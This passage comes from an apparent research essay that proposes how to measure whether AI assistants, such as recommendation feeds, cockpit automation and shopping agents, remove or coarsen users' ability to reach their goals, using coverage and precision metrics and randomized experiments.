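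Gains can also hide losses. If an assistant makes ten targets unattainable and ten others attainable, coverage stays the same, but someone who needed one of the first ten is worse off. Adding targets can lower average precision even when nobody has lost anything. Suppose people could attain 50 of 100 targets with a 90% success rate, and the assistant leaves those unchanged but makes the other 50 attainable with a 30% success rate. Average precision falls from 90% to 60%. Researchers should therefore compare precision only for targets attainable both with and without the assistant, and report new and lost targets separately.

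### A feed, a cockpit and a shopping agent

The table shows how the test could work in three settings.

| | Feed | Cockpit | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Almost no betting videos | A given altitude or an unusually steep climb | A particular item below a given price |
| Comparison | A chronological feed with search | A simulator with automation and limits off | People buying for themselves |
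| Removal | No setting keeps the videos out | A hard limit blocks the climb | The agent never deals with the seller |
| Coarsening | The setting works only sometimes | The aircraft strays from the altitude | The agent buys something else or pays too much |
| Retest | Finding videos by search alone | Flying by hand | Bargaining without the agent |
| Override | Changing the feed and reopening the app | Taking over after an unexpected fault | Changing an order before payment |

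Feeds are the easiest to test because researchers can copy accounts. In the TikTok study, four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos were shown about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts were. Researchers can therefore try a different action on each copy to see what each would do for the same user, which is impossible with people. Copied accounts could be used to measure coverage, but measuring precision would still require real users, who may not know which buttons to press. Researchers also need to identify the videos reliably. The language model Kaplan and colleagues used to sort them missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a check against human judgements.

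Pilots would be harder to recruit in large numbers, and no airline should stop them practising for an experiment. But an airline could give extra simulator sessions to a randomly chosen group and test all the pilots before and after. The first test would provide the baseline that the 747 study lacked. Testing the effect of hard limits would require a separate set of emergencies, including some in which exceeding the limit is the right decision, because on routine flights the limits would seem to remove nothing of value.

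A shopping test would need a comparison group of people trading without agents and an override test, both of which *Project Deal* lacked. Every participant traded through an agent, so the experiment could compare strong agents with weak ones but not agents with people. Participants couldn't step in once trading began, which ruled out an override test. One employee, for example, couldn't stop his agent from buying him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

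The experiment suggests that people could influence the result by naming a price but not by choosing a bargaining style. Some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. An assigned-target test could confirm this by giving people the same item and varying one instruction at a time. It should include people who bargain for themselves, because aggressive bargaining may not work for them either.

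### Results that would count against the distinction

If coverage and precision rose and fell together across many assistants, one number would be enough to measure both harms. The experiment with random seeds is evidence against this pattern, but it involved only one image model, and its designers chose a restriction they expected to produce a trade-off. Commercial assistants might be different, because a company that neglects its users could easily do badly on both measures.

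The distinction would also be weaker if the split usually changed a lot with the threshold. Removal would then be a name for severe coarsening, as the weighted draw between the 9:10 and the 10:40 suggests. The distinction would also matter less if both harms usually had the same remedy, since a regulator would have little reason to ask which had occurred.

Even if the two numbers were clearly different, they might not correspond to two separate harms to the person. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to use the removal or the coarsening version of the travel assistant for several months. Both versions have the same overall success rate when the targets are random. They could then compare how often people in each group missed appointments, how much time they spent recovering from failures, and how much they would pay for an assistant that booked every flight as asked.

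People with the removal version might do better only because a refusal warns them early. To check this, another group could use a coarsening version that shows them the result of its draw before booking and lets them decline. If this group did as well as people with the removal version, the harm from coarsening would come mostly from finding out too late. If all three groups did equally well and would pay the same for a better assistant, it would be hard to argue that removal and coarsening harm people in different ways.
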